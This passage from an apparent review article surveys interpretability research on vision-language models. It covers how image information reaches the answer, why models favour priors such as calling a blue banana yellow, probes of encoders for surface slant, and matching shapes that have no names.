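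As with shape and texture, reliance differs from preference. Knockout measures how much the model relies on a route, while patching in conflicting information measures which route prevails when they disagree. If the answer follows the image tokens, they outweigh the question's tokens, but the question's tokens might still contribute when the two agree.

LLaVA-1.5 doesn't fit this account as neatly as Qwen does. In the patching experiment, it also named objects by the direct route. But when Salazar and colleagues kept the question's tokens from attending to the image, its accuracy at naming shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without any image. Blocking the direct route lowered it by only half a point. So LLaVA seems able to do without the supposed main route but not the supposed fallback. Perhaps the last token can only find the dog if the question's tokens have already processed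 the image, or perhaps the blocking damages the question's tokens more generally. Neither experiment shows which explanation is right.

### One token after the image

Some VLMs pass nearly all information about the image through a single token. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared LLaVA and similar models with Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained from scratch to generate images as well as text. All of these models mark the end of the image with a token. In some early layers of Chameleon, this token received 40% to 50% of the attention from text tokens to the image part of the input.

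A token can receive attention without containing anything useful, so Serra and colleagues took the marker's hidden state for many animal photographs, found the 30 most similar states for each, and calculated the share that came from photographs of the same class. The share exceeded 0.4 in Chameleon and 0.25 in Emu3. The last image token in Chameleon received even more attention in later layers, between 66% and 86%, but its share was close to zero. In LLaVA, the ordinary image tokens had shares above 0.4, while the marker contained little information about the class.

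Blocking the text from attending to this one marker harmed Chameleon's and Emu3's captions more than blocking it from attending to all the image tokens. The warning from Salazar and colleagues is a reason to treat knockout results with some caution, but a large drop is easier to interpret here than no drop would be, because no fallback made up for the loss. Editing the marker's state also changed what the models wrote about the image.

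Generating images is not enough to produce such a bottleneck. Janus and VILA-U, two other models in the comparison, also generate images, but they build on existing language models, and the information stays spread over many image tokens. In Chameleon and Emu3, the hidden states of images and text also remain in separate regions up to the last layers, whereas in LLaVA they increasingly mix. This separation might be why Chameleon and Emu3 need a single point of exchange.

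### Why VLMs named classes worse than their own encoders

LLaVA names objects less accurately than CLIP, even though its vision encoder comes from CLIP. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) found that LLaVA-1.5 7B gave the correct ImageNet label for 22.8% of photographs, compared with 74.8% for the CLIP model it uses. GPT-4 Turbo reached 60.6% when the prompt listed the class names.

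The first of these comparisons exaggerates the difference. CLIP chose from the 1,000 labels, while LLaVA wrote freely and its answer counted only if it contained the exact label, so "dog" for a photograph of a beagle would be wrong. LLaVA was still 46 percentage points behind when both models had 100 candidate labels, and 6 points behind when they had only two. When Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA score every class name by its probability, corrected for how probable the name is without the image, its ImageNet accuracy rose to 47.6%.

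Information about the class does reach the end of the language model. A linear probe on LLaVA's last layer identified the class of 77.1% of photographs, not far below the 85.2% for a probe on CLIP's output. This shows that LLaVA's hidden states separate beagles from other breeds, but not that LLaVA has connected the beagle states with the word "beagle", because the probe learns the class names from labeled photographs.

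According to Zhang and colleagues, missing connections of this kind were the main cause. LLaVA's accuracy was 82.7% for classes mentioned more than 10,000 times in its image-and-text training data and 3.0% for those mentioned fewer than ten times. CLIP's accuracy on the same classes was unrelated to how often they appeared in LLaVA's data. The language model's training text surely included the word "beagle", and CLIP could recognise the dog, but LLaVA needed examples that linked the word to images of the dog.

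Further training supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained only LLaVA's connector on ImageNet photographs and their labels, and accuracy rose to 85.7%, about the same as CLIP with a trained linear head. On three other collections of images, training on captions that included the class name worked nearly as well as training on labels. So the language model could already produce the right words, and improving how the connector converted the image vectors was enough to get them.

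Better naming also helped LLaVA answer questions that don't ask for a name, such as which continent the guinea pig in a picture comes from. After training on ImageNet together with LLaVA's usual data, the model's accuracy on such questions rose by 11.8 points to 49.8%. This is some evidence that the information behind a label is also used in inferences in a VLM, as Block would require of a concept. Training on ImageNet alone lowered the accuracy to 30.6%, so a model can become much better at labeling objects while becoming worse at answering other questions about them.

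All these figures come from models released by early 2024. Zhang and colleagues traced the gap to training data, which differs from model to model, so the figures don't show how the VLMs of 2026 compare with their encoders. Their results suggest that a newer model would show little or no gap on a class it had often encountered in pictures and text together. Anyone with an open model can check this by giving the VLM and its encoder the same photographs and list of names, then comparing the errors with how often each name occurs in the training data.

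## Why models call a blue banana yellow

When a user shows a VLM a picture of a blue banana and asks what colour it is, the model sometimes answers "yellow". Yellow is its prior, the answer its training makes most likely without the image. The model may not have encoded the blue, or it may have encoded it and still answered from its prior.

When a model calls a blue banana yellow, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the blue or detected it but gave more weight to its prior that bananas are yellow. Suppose the prior adds 3 to the logit for "yellow". If the model detects the blue and this adds 2 to the logit for "blue", "yellow" wins 3 to 2. If the model doesn't detect the blue, "yellow" wins 3 to 0. A better vision encoder would help a model that doesn't detect the blue, but a model that does detect it needs to give the image more weight.

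### Recoloured objects in ten models

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tested ten VLMs with up to 72 billion parameters on Visual-Counterfact. This collection has 493 images of everyday objects in the wrong colour and 727 images in which the usually smaller of two objects is the larger one.

The researchers applied the logit lens to the last token after every layer. They compared the logits for the visible colour and the object's usual colour, taking the highest value among several spellings of each word. The crossover layer is the first where the visible colour takes the higher logit and keeps it at the next layer. The table gives the average depth of this layer in the decoder and the share of colour images on which the visible colour still had the higher logit at the end. The distance measure below explains the last column.

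| Model | Crossover depth | Visible colour wins | Distance in successes / distance in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 58% | 0.96 |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 87% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 75% | 1.02 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 96% | 0.96 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 91% | 1.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 91% | 0.81 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 96% | 1.00 |

The models usually answer with the visible colour and less often call a blue banana "yellow". An early crossover doesn't guarantee success, since LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B cross over at similar depths but end with very different results. The size results are harder to trust, because agreement with the original results fell to about half when the researchers changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?". This suggests that the models were partly reacting to keywords.

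The 58% figure for InternVL2-8B probably overstates its errors. The figure compares only two words at the point where the answer begins. For this model and LLaVA-Next, the visible colour ranked between 69th and 559th among all words at that point, and both models would probably have begun their answers with a word such as "The". In a later experiment in the same paper, InternVL2-8B gave the visible colour for 83.6% of 293 images without any intervention.

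### What the hidden states contain when the answer is wrong

To find out whether the models had registered the unusual colour, the researchers ran each one on the blue banana and on an ordinary yellow banana, and measured the distance between the two hidden states:

distance = ‖*h*<sub>blue</sub> − *h*<sub>yellow</sub>‖

They took this measurement three quarters of the way to the crossover layer. If the errors came from missing the blue, the distance should be much smaller on images where the model failed. In six of the ten models, the distance did not differ significantly between successes and failures. In three others, it was larger for failures. Only LLaVA-1.5-7B fit the explanation that the model missed the blue. Its distance was 20% larger for successes, but it had only 33 failures.

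A large distance shows that the two pictures affect the hidden states differently, but not that the states contain "blue". To test for that, the researchers also trained linear probes and scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A tenth of the way through the decoder, the AUC was above 0.86 in all seven smaller models. The probes' confidence also differed by less than 0.03 between images where the model succeeded and images where it failed.

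These probes may not have identified the colour either. A probe trained without labels for specific attributes, such as colour, could learn to separate recoloured objects from ordinary ones. It would then detect that the banana's colour is odd, but not which colour it is. The results are therefore good evidence that the failing models encoded something unusual, but weaker evidence that they encoded blue. The paper's limitations section suggests training probes on specific attribute labels as a more targeted test.

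Across the paper's seven smaller models, the average gap between the two colours' final logits correlated strongly with the success rate (ρ = 0.847, on a scale from −1 to 1), while the distance between hidden states did not (ρ = 0.198). This contrast is less informative than it looks. The success rate is the share of images on which the gap is positive, so a model with a larger average gap will almost inevitably have a higher success rate. The distances are also hard to compare between models, because doubling every number in a model's hidden states would double the distance without adding any information. With only seven models, the analysis could also easily miss a real correlation. Comparing successes and failures within each model avoids the problem of scale and gives better evidence.

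### Replacing the blue banana's hidden states

The researchers then tested whether the hidden states near the crossover affect the answer. They replaced the states from the blue banana's run with those from the yellow banana's run, using 100 images for each of nine models. Replacing the states of all tokens changed the answer from the visible colour to the usual one for 60% to 84% of images. Replacing only the last token's state did so for 0% to 1%.

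The large effect was close to guaranteed. Both runs contain the same question, and the later layers work from the hidden states they receive. After a full replacement, those states come from the yellow banana, so the answer should begin as it would for a yellow banana. The experiment confirms that colour information passes through this layer, but it can't show where the answer is settled between the image and the model's prior. It also doesn't show that the new answer comes from the prior, because the hidden states now contain yellow too. A green banana would have been a more useful donor, since "green" would then indicate the donor image and "yellow" the prior.

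In most models, replacing only the image tokens changed nearly as many answers as replacing all the tokens, while replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers. Near the crossover, then, the answer still depends on colour information in the image tokens. "Blue" becomes the more readable answer at the last token in the crossover layer, but later layers can still change the answer. Qwen2-VL-7B was an exception. Replacing its image tokens changed 57 answers, compared with 82 for all tokens, so some of the colour information had probably already moved into the text tokens.

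If the blue is present but outweighed, strengthening it should correct the errors. The researchers averaged the hidden states for 200 recoloured images, subtracted the average for the ordinary versions, and added the resulting vector to every token. They also tried using a sparse autoencoder to raise 50 features associated with recoloured images and lower 50 associated with ordinary ones. The best settings improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points in the three models tested. For InternVL2-8B, the best setting corrected 14 of about 48 errors and introduced 3 new ones.

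The intervention was crude, so the small gain is only weak evidence against the explanation. An average over objects of many different colours can't contain much information about blue. It may instead encode that the object's colour is unusual. The gains were also largest in early layers and almost disappeared at InternVL2-8B's crossover. This fits the researchers' view that an intervention has to come before the prior outweighs the visual evidence, but it would also fit a model that had encoded the colour too weakly.

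### An ostrich with three legs

VLMs answer from their priors much more often when they count. VLMBias is a test that pairs an ordinary picture with an edited one, such as an ostrich with two legs and an ostrich with three, and asks the same question about both. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 197 of these pairs. It counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 ordinary pictures, it gave the same number for the edited version. Changing the question to "Count the legs of this animal" hardly helped.

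The researchers trained a separate probe for each decoder layer to read a count from one to nine from the last token. They kept only the layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on new images. In 49.8% of the cases where the 3B model wrongly gave the familiar count, and 62.5% for the 7B model, a probe at a middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50% before the familiar count became more likely at a later layer.

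These probes were trained to identify particular counts, so they are a more direct test than the colour probes. They could still have learned a shortcut. If most of the edited birds have three legs, a probe could output "three" by detecting a bird and signs of editing, without any representation of the number of legs.

Zhou and colleagues tested when the true count affects the answer by copying the last token's state from the 3B model's run on the edited picture into its run on the ordinary picture. They measured how far this moved the logit for the edited count relative to the logit for the familiar one. The effect was 0.067 at the start of layer 27 and 0.227 after that layer's attention step. The layer's MLP added nothing. So a good part of the influence comes from information that attention brings to the last token from other tokens at this layer, which may explain why replacing the last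 token near the crossover had so little effect in the colour experiment.

Even at the final layer, where the copied state carries the whole effect of the edit, the relative logit moved by 0.301. Since *e*<sup>0.301</sup> is about 1.35, an extra leg multiplies the odds of the true count over the familiar one by only about 1.35. If the model gave "two" 20 times the probability of "three" for the ordinary ostrich, it would still give "two" about 15 times the probability of "three" for the ostrich with three legs.

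Further training can make a model's answers depend more on the difference between edited and ordinary pictures. When Zhou and colleagues trained the language decoder on VLMBias pairs and left the vision encoder unchanged, accuracy on the pictures they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. Some of this gain could be memorisation, because the training used altered copies of pictures from the same test. But even memorising the answers requires telling the edited pictures from the ordinary ones, so the vision encoder must already have provided some information that distinguishes them.

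### Heads that bring in stored knowledge

A VLM can also make the opposite mistake and, when shown a blue strawberry, claim that strawberries are usually blue. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five VLMs recoloured objects from Visual-Counterfact and asked what colour each object usually is. The models answered more than 91% of questions correctly with ordinary pictures, but only 17.7% to 55.7% with recoloured ones, as they often gave the colour in the picture. Errors like "yellow" for a blue banana therefore don't mean that VLMs generally favour their priors over the image.

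The researchers looked for the attention heads that affect whether a model names the colour in the picture or the object's usual colour. They gave a model the same recoloured picture with two questions, one about each colour. They then copied the last-token output of one head at a time from one run to the other. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads had a clear effect on the choice of colour, most of them in the second half of the decoder.

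Lietzow and colleagues then switched off all the heads that had pushed the answer towards the donor run's colour. Between 68% and 96% of the answers about the usual colour changed to the visible colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the visible colour changed to the usual one. They concluded that the models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to bring in stored knowledge. Some of these heads, close to the output, write a colour word directly into the last token's state. Most of the others seem to control which information the last token receives, and in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT they shift attention from the image to the text when the question is about the usual colour.

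There is strong evidence that stored knowledge depends on a few heads, because removing them removes most of the answers that use it. The evidence that following the image needs no special heads is weaker, because another route may preserve the answer after an ablation, as with LLaVA's routes for naming an object. The researchers also chose the heads by comparing two questions about one image, which could favour heads that respond to the word "usually". When they instead compared two images with one question, switching off the heads they found changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the visible colour. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) also reports that some heads in the upper layers strengthen visual evidence and others strengthen stored knowledge, and that intervening on them could move answers in either direction.

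The heads are not specific to colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search with pictures such as a snowplow clearing sand, where the competing answers are "snow" and "sand", and found most of the same heads. Switching off the heads found in this second search changed between 38.1% and 59.3% of the answers from stored knowledge, depending on the model, and between 3.7% and 14.3% of those from the image. However, each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, and the difference was not significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

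It is still unclear whether these heads cause the blue banana error, because Lietzow and colleagues analysed only pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly. That excludes every case where the model answered "yellow" when asked about the banana in the picture. The obvious test is to switch off the same heads in those cases. If the answer changes to "blue", the heads were supplying the usual colour even though the question was about the picture.

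### How many errors have readable evidence

Recoloured bananas and edited ostriches are rare outside experiments, so Veikherman and colleagues tested models on ordinary photographs, asking about the colour, material or shape of an object. Using a probe, they estimated that most errors occurred despite readable evidence. The probe can miss evidence or mistake something else for it, so they also calculated bounds on the true shares of errors with and without readable evidence.

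For the lower bound, they added noise to the object in each photograph, which should make the probe find evidence less often:

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − (errors where the probe finds nothing) / (errors where it finds nothing after the noise)

Suppose the probe finds nothing in 15% of errors, and in 60% of the same errors after the noise. If we assume that it finds nothing at least 60% of the time when the evidence is truly missing, the evidence can be missing in at most 0.15/0.60 = 25% of errors. At least 75% must then have it. This calculation gave the lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. For an upper bound, the researchers blurred everything around the object to make the evidence clearer:

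share of errors with evidence ≤ (errors where the probe finds evidence) / (errors where it finds evidence after the blurring)

The blurring barely increased how often the probe found evidence, so the upper bound rules out little.

The lower bound is reliable only if its assumption about the probe holds. It may not hold for ordinary photographs, where objects often have their usual colour. Hidden states that identify a banana could favour "yellow" even if the model had missed the colour of this particular banana. The probe would then count stored knowledge as visual evidence, and mild noise that leaves the banana recognisable might not reveal the mistake. Recoloured objects avoid this problem, so it would be useful to calculate the same bounds for Visual-Counterfact.

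The bounds also don't measure how often a prior causes an error. If a model calls a red traffic light green, the red may be readable from its hidden states, but "green" isn't obviously the model's prior. The model could have used the colour of another object instead. The bounds limit how many errors can be cases where the model registered the evidence but didn't use it, and only some of those are answers from a prior.

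To check the diagnosis, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the text to the object's image tokens. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the probe, since extra attention should help most when there is evidence to use. But about three quarters of the errors with such evidence remained, and the change also made 4.74% of the previously correct answers wrong.

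### Attention to the right place

A model can attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the deeper layers of several VLMs paid more attention to the region containing the answer than to the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly. They then used this attention to darken the less relevant parts of each image and had the model answer again. Across eight models and four sets of questions, most of them about text in documents and photographs, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points.

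Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models perceive the answer but fail to use it. However, attention shows only where a model takes information from, and a model could attend to the right line of a receipt and still misread the number. The improvement doesn't rule out such a misreading, because the vision encoder processes the darkened image from scratch and may perceive the text better. Four of the eight models, including the one with the largest gain, also used images highlighted using a different model's attention, that of Qwen2.5-VL, so their improvement doesn't show that they had found the right region themselves.

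Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, provides better evidence that a VLM can learn to use its encoder's output more effectively. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026), Zhang, Liao and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to play simple games and act in a simulated home. The model also improved by up to about 11 percentage points at answering questions about single images from these environments. In a frozen-lake game, probes of the vision encoder identified the number of holes with 66% to 69% accuracy throughout training, while probe accuracy in a middle layer of the decoder rose from 81% to 92%.

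The model also paid slightly more attention to image tokens after training. Adding a fixed amount to those tokens' attention scores in the untrained model reproduced part of the improvement. The encoder probes probably missed some information, because the decoder gets its information about the image from the encoder's output, yet its states gave better results than that output even before training. But the attention intervention doesn't depend on any probe, and it improved the answers without changing the encoder.

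### Which errors are failures of perception

Veikherman and colleagues estimate that 15.6% of LLaVA's errors and 30.0% of Qwen's are failures of perception, though the lower bounds allow up to 22.5% and 39.0%. In the counting study, the true count never met the probes' criterion in about half of the 3B model's prior-following errors and over a third of the 7B model's. Some of these may be failures of perception, but the criterion was strict. For the recoloured objects, the evidence suggests that the models rarely fail to detect the change, though they may not register the exact colour.

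A model can also answer from its prior because it fails to perceive what is in the image. Zhou and colleagues blurred the images from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until the outlines of objects disappeared. Depending on the model, 28.7% to 48.1% of answers stayed the same at every step. In one photograph, the cows were eating grain, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hay" from the start. As the blur increased, it stopped justifying the answer with details of the picture and began to cite what cows usually eat. By the last step it could perceive almost nothing, so a prior-based answer there is weak evidence of whether the model would have ignored clear visual details.

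## How vision-language models judge slant and shapes that have no name

VLMs often answer questions about images badly when no common word gives the right answer, even when a probe can read much of the necessary information from the vision encoder. These questions differ from asking the color of a blue banana, which a VLM may call yellow although the right answer is a common word. For example, a surface can tilt by 37° or 38°, and a scribble may not look like anything that has a name.

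### A folded surface covered in dots

People can judge how steeply a surface slants from its texture alone, because dots on a surface that slopes away look smaller and flatter the farther away they are. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs can do the same. Their computer-drawn images show two flat, dotted surfaces that meet at a fold, which is either convex, like the ridge of a roof, or concave, like an open book. No shading, colour or outline reveals the shape.

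The researchers varied the optical slant, which corresponds directly to the distortion of the dots, from 25° to 60°. They also varied the field of view, the angle that the scene takes up in front of the viewer, from 5° to 60°. They then asked for the physical slant, which is the angle between the surface and a plane that directly faces the viewer:

physical slant = optical slant − *s* × (field of view / 4)

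Here *s* is +1 for a convex fold and −1 for a concave one. With an optical slant of 45° and a field of view of 40°, the physical slant is 45° − 10° = 35° if the fold is convex and 45° + 10° = 55° if it is concave. To find the physical slant, a viewer therefore needs to know which way the surface folds and how wide the view is, as well as how distorted the dots are.

The researchers combined ten optical slants, ten fields of view and two kinds of fold, and drew each of the 200 combinations with 12 different random dot patterns. They used 2,000 of the images for training and 400 for testing.

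People are not accurate at this task either. In earlier experiments by Todd and colleagues, people judged the slant of regularly dotted surfaces to be about 0.56 times its true value, so a surface slanted by 50° would look slanted by 28°. Convex surfaces looked steeper than concave ones with the same slant, and a wider field of view made surfaces look steeper. At a field of view of 5°, people could no longer tell convex from concave. Despite these errors, their judgments changed smoothly as the surface changed.

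CNNs that learned only to reproduce dotted images, without being given any angles, made errors much like those people make, but CNNs trained on the correct angles did not. Whether a network makes human-like errors therefore seems to depend on what it learns to do, and VLMs learn a different task from either group of CNNs.

### Answers of 0° and 45°

Zhang and colleagues asked VLMs for an angle between −90° and +90°, with negative numbers for concave folds. The models kept giving the same few answers, most often 0°, 45° and −45°. Often, a single number made up more than half of a model's answers. More detailed instructions, technical wording and hints about how dots change near a fold did not help. Nor did four example images with their correct angles.

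The researchers also tested 12 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen3.6 answered exactly 0° for 274 of the 400 test images, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered exactly −45° for 301. The GPT models' answers varied more, but their errors were still large. The 12 models were between 46% and 58% accurate at distinguishing convex from concave, about the same as guessing.

The models made little use of the images. A program that always answers 0° would be wrong by about 42.5° on average, which is the average physical slant in the experiment if we ignore signs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model that the researchers studied most closely, did worse, with an error of 48.3°.

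### What the vision encoder contains

The models might have failed because their vision encoders did not register the slant. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on the image tokens that Qwen2.5-VL-3B passes to its language decoder. They scored the probes with *R*²:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. The score was 0.988 for optical slant, 0.884 for field of view and 0.828 for physical slant. Another probe distinguished convex from concave folds with 96% accuracy.

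The probe could read these properties at different depths. Optical slant was almost absent from the raw patches, but the probe scored 0.992 after the first of the encoder's 32 layers. Physical slant started at 0.329, peaked at 0.879 a little past the middle of the encoder, and then fell. The researchers found a similar rise in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Chameleon, which process images in quite different ways.

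The score of 0.828 for physical slant does not show that slant is readable in a graded form. The probe was wrong by 14.5° on average, which is possible with this score only if concave folds have negative angles. The correct answers then form two groups, one around −51° and one around +34°. A probe that only separated convex from concave folds, and always gave the average of the correct group, would score about 0.93 and be wrong by about 10°. The researchers also point out that their probes gave more than 330 different answers for the 400 images, but a linear regression gives a different number for almost any two images, even if it has learned very little.

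The result for optical slant is much stronger, because optical slant has the same range for both kinds of fold. The image tokens evidently contain a graded measure of how distorted the dots are. They also contain the direction of the fold and the field of view, the other two things needed to calculate the physical slant.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode the geometry but fail to express it in language. That is probably part of the explanation, since a model that used the optical slant at all should give larger angles for steeper surfaces. But the decoder would also have to combine three pieces of information, and it may fail there too. Asking the models only how distorted the dots are, on a scale from 1 to 100, would help separate the two problems.

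The researchers also cite Chameleon, where the geometric information almost disappears from the image tokens in the last layer. They take this as a sign that the final step of producing language discards the information. However, the image tokens' last-layer states come too late to affect the answer, as in the ViTs that count objects.

The researchers switched off every attention head in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one at a time, to find out whether a particular part of the decoder causes the repeated answers. Switching off a head usually only moved answers from one favoured number to another, and it never made them vary smoothly with the slant. The cause may be spread over many heads or lie outside them.

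### Training a model to answer in degrees

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the 2,000 training images and their correct angles. The table shows its answers to the 400 test images after different numbers of passes through the training set.

| Passes | Average error | Different answers given | Uses of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.3° | 3 | 208 |
| 3 | 18.9° | 38 | 114 |
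| 10 | 5.6° | 70 | 30 |
| 100 | 4.7° | 171 | 10 |

After 100 passes, the model also told convex from concave in 96.8% of the images, compared with about 86% for people and 96.4% for the CNNs trained without angles. Like people, it made more mistakes when the field of view was small.

Some clustering remained after training. The test images have 200 different correct answers, so a perfect model would give each about twice, but the trained model gave one answer ten times. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that training doesn't fully remove the problem. The remaining clusters are much less serious than the original ones, though, because they lie close to the correct angles.

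An error of 4.7° is well below the 10° that a model could achieve by recognising only the direction of the fold, so the trained model must use graded information. But the test images show the same 200 combinations as the training images, with new dot patterns, so the model may have learned to match each image to one of 200 answers. Testing it on angles absent from the training images would show whether it can also estimate the values in between.

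The way language models learn numbers may explain why they need this training. As in CLIP's training, the loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, here the next token, so it doesn't favor near misses over larger errors. Suppose the correct answer is "42", a single token to which the model gives a probability of 0.2. The loss is about 1.6 whether the model gives the other 0.8 to "41" or to "7". Round numbers are also especially common in text, which makes them likely answers when a model has little other information. Zhang and colleagues offer the point about the loss as speculation and did not test it by training a model with a loss that depends on the size of the error.

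### Why this is not categorical perception

Repeating a few answers may seem like categorical perception, in which differences across a category boundary seem larger than equal differences within a category. This effect is behind the colour bands in Block's rainbow. Researchers first described it in speech. In 1957, Liberman and colleagues found that American listeners could tell /ba/ from /da/ more easily than two versions of /ba/ that differed by the same physical amount.

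Neural networks develop categorical perception when they learn to classify. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, made a series of images in which a handwritten 4 gradually turns into a 9. They measured the distance between a network's hidden states for each pair of neighbouring images. The distances were all similar before training, but afterwards they peaked clearly where the network's classification changed from 4 to 9.

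The effect is stronger in deeper layers. In a CNN trained to distinguish cats from dogs, the early layers responded most to visible changes, such as the point in the series where a tongue appeared. In the last hidden layer, only images on opposite sides of the cat–dog boundary were far apart.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain the effect as an efficient use of limited precision. They show that a network that classifies well has to keep the following quantity low:

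cost = ½ × average of (uncertainty about the category / sensitivity to small changes)

Suppose the uncertainty is 4 near a boundary and 1 far from it, and the sensitivity is 1 in both places. The loss is ½ × (4 + 1)/2 = 1.25. If the network raises its sensitivity near the boundary to 1.33 and lowers it elsewhere to 0.67, the loss falls to ½ × (3 + 1.5)/2, or about 1.13. A network with a fixed total sensitivity therefore has a lower loss if it puts more of that sensitivity near the boundary.

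The slant answers show no category boundary, which is the main feature of categorical perception. If a VLM had categories for slant, its answer would stay the same over a range of angles and then change abruptly. A model that answers 0° for most of the images, almost regardless of the slant, has no such point of change. The most common answers also depend on things unrelated to the surface. When a prompt included −23° as an example of the answer format, a small model called Moondream repeated −23°. Running the same Qwen model with different software changed its most common answers.

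The decoder could still have categories for slant that its answers do not reveal. Zhang and colleagues did not trace slant through the decoder's layers. Researchers could look for these categories with Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's method, by measuring the distances between the decoder's hidden states for surfaces with slightly different slants and checking whether the distances peak at certain angles.

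### Earlier signs of the same gap

Simpler tests had already shown the gap between what probes can detect and what models answer. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven tasks with lines, circles and other basic shapes. The tasks include judging whether two circles overlap, counting how often two lines cross and identifying which letter of a word is circled in red. Four leading models of the time averaged 58.07% accuracy, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 77.84%. Most models did better when the shapes were farther apart.

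Linear probes on the vision encoders of two small open models solved the overlapping circles and the crossing lines with at least 99.47% accuracy, so these encoders captured the information needed for both tasks. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on these tasks, and the researchers couldn't probe the four leading models because their weights are not public.

A year later, *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) also located the problem in the language model's ability to interpret visual representations. On six tasks that depend on vision, such as finding the point in one image that corresponds to a marked point in another, VLMs often did no better than chance. Their vision encoders nevertheless had representations suitable for the tasks. Probes at every layer of the VLM were about as accurate as the vision model alone, which suggests that the visual information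 did not degrade on its way through.

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, examined the vectors that other tokens receive when they attend to an image token. In LLaVA-OneVision, the best of these vectors matched corresponding points in two images with a score of 46.1, compared with 36.9 for the connector's output. The 46.1 is optimistic because the researchers chose the best result from all heads and layers. The decoder thus makes some visual information easier to use but then fails to use it. On questions about which paintings share a style, the researchers estimated that the right information was present but missing from the answer in 33.3% of cases.

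### Matching things with and without names

None of these studies explained why a decoder would not use information it has. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, proposed that VLMs compare things by naming them. If a marked point is on a bicycle pedal, the model can look for "pedal" in the other picture, but there is no common word for the place where two tubes of the frame meet.

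The researchers gave VLMs a picture with a marked item and a second picture with four candidates, one of which matched. The items were object parts with and without familiar names, photographs of celebrities and of invented people, and drawings of common shapes and of random squiggles. The researchers asked the model for an answer, and separately compared its hidden states for the marked item with those for each candidate and chose the most similar. This comparison needs no training, so unlike a probe it can't learn the task. The table shows the accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing would give 25%.

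| | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Most similar hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with a name | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Object parts without a name | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Faces the model knows | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

The items without names are partly harder to tell apart because squiggles resemble each other more than a star resembles a circle. But accuracy was only 14 points lower on squiggles than on common shapes for the hidden states, compared with 43 points lower for the immediate answers, so visual difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The faces support the theory less well, because this model's hidden states were about 8 points more accurate than the better of its two answers whether or not the model recognized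 the face.

The researchers reported the result from the best layer for each comparison of hidden states, so those figures are somewhat too high. The pattern also didn't fully hold when Qwen3-VL-8B matched paintings by style. It did better with painters it could identify, but its written reasoning then beat the hidden states, 73.0% to 68.2%.

The logit lens gave some evidence of naming inside the model. In Gemma 3 12B, a token on a drawing of a star first produced unrelated words such as "and", then "triangle" and "pointed", and finally "star". A token on a squiggle produced "legs". To measure how well such words separate two items, the researchers collected the top word for each of an item's tokens and calculated the Jaccard distance between the two sets:

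distance = 1 − (number of words in both sets) / (number of words in either set)

If one item produces "star", "yellow" and "point" and the other produces "circle", "yellow" and "round", they share one of five distinct words, so the distance is 0.8. In the later layers, where the words start to make sense, the distances were larger for known shapes and faces than for unknown ones.

### When describing something makes it harder to recognise

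Written reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on squiggles by 19 points. When a shape had no name, VLMs made up descriptions of it. The smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, for instance, described a "roof-like" structure at the top of a tangle of lines and picked the wrong candidate because of it.

People can have a similar problem. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews experiments on verbal overshadowing, in which people who described a face in words were later worse at picking it out of a line-up. When 31 laboratories repeated the experiment and had people describe the face straight after seeing it on video, correct identifications fell by 4 percentage points. When people waited 20 minutes before describing it, as in one of the original experiments, correct identifications fell by 16 points. The comparison with VLMs is loose, because people have to remember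 the face, whereas a VLM can still attend to the image while it writes.

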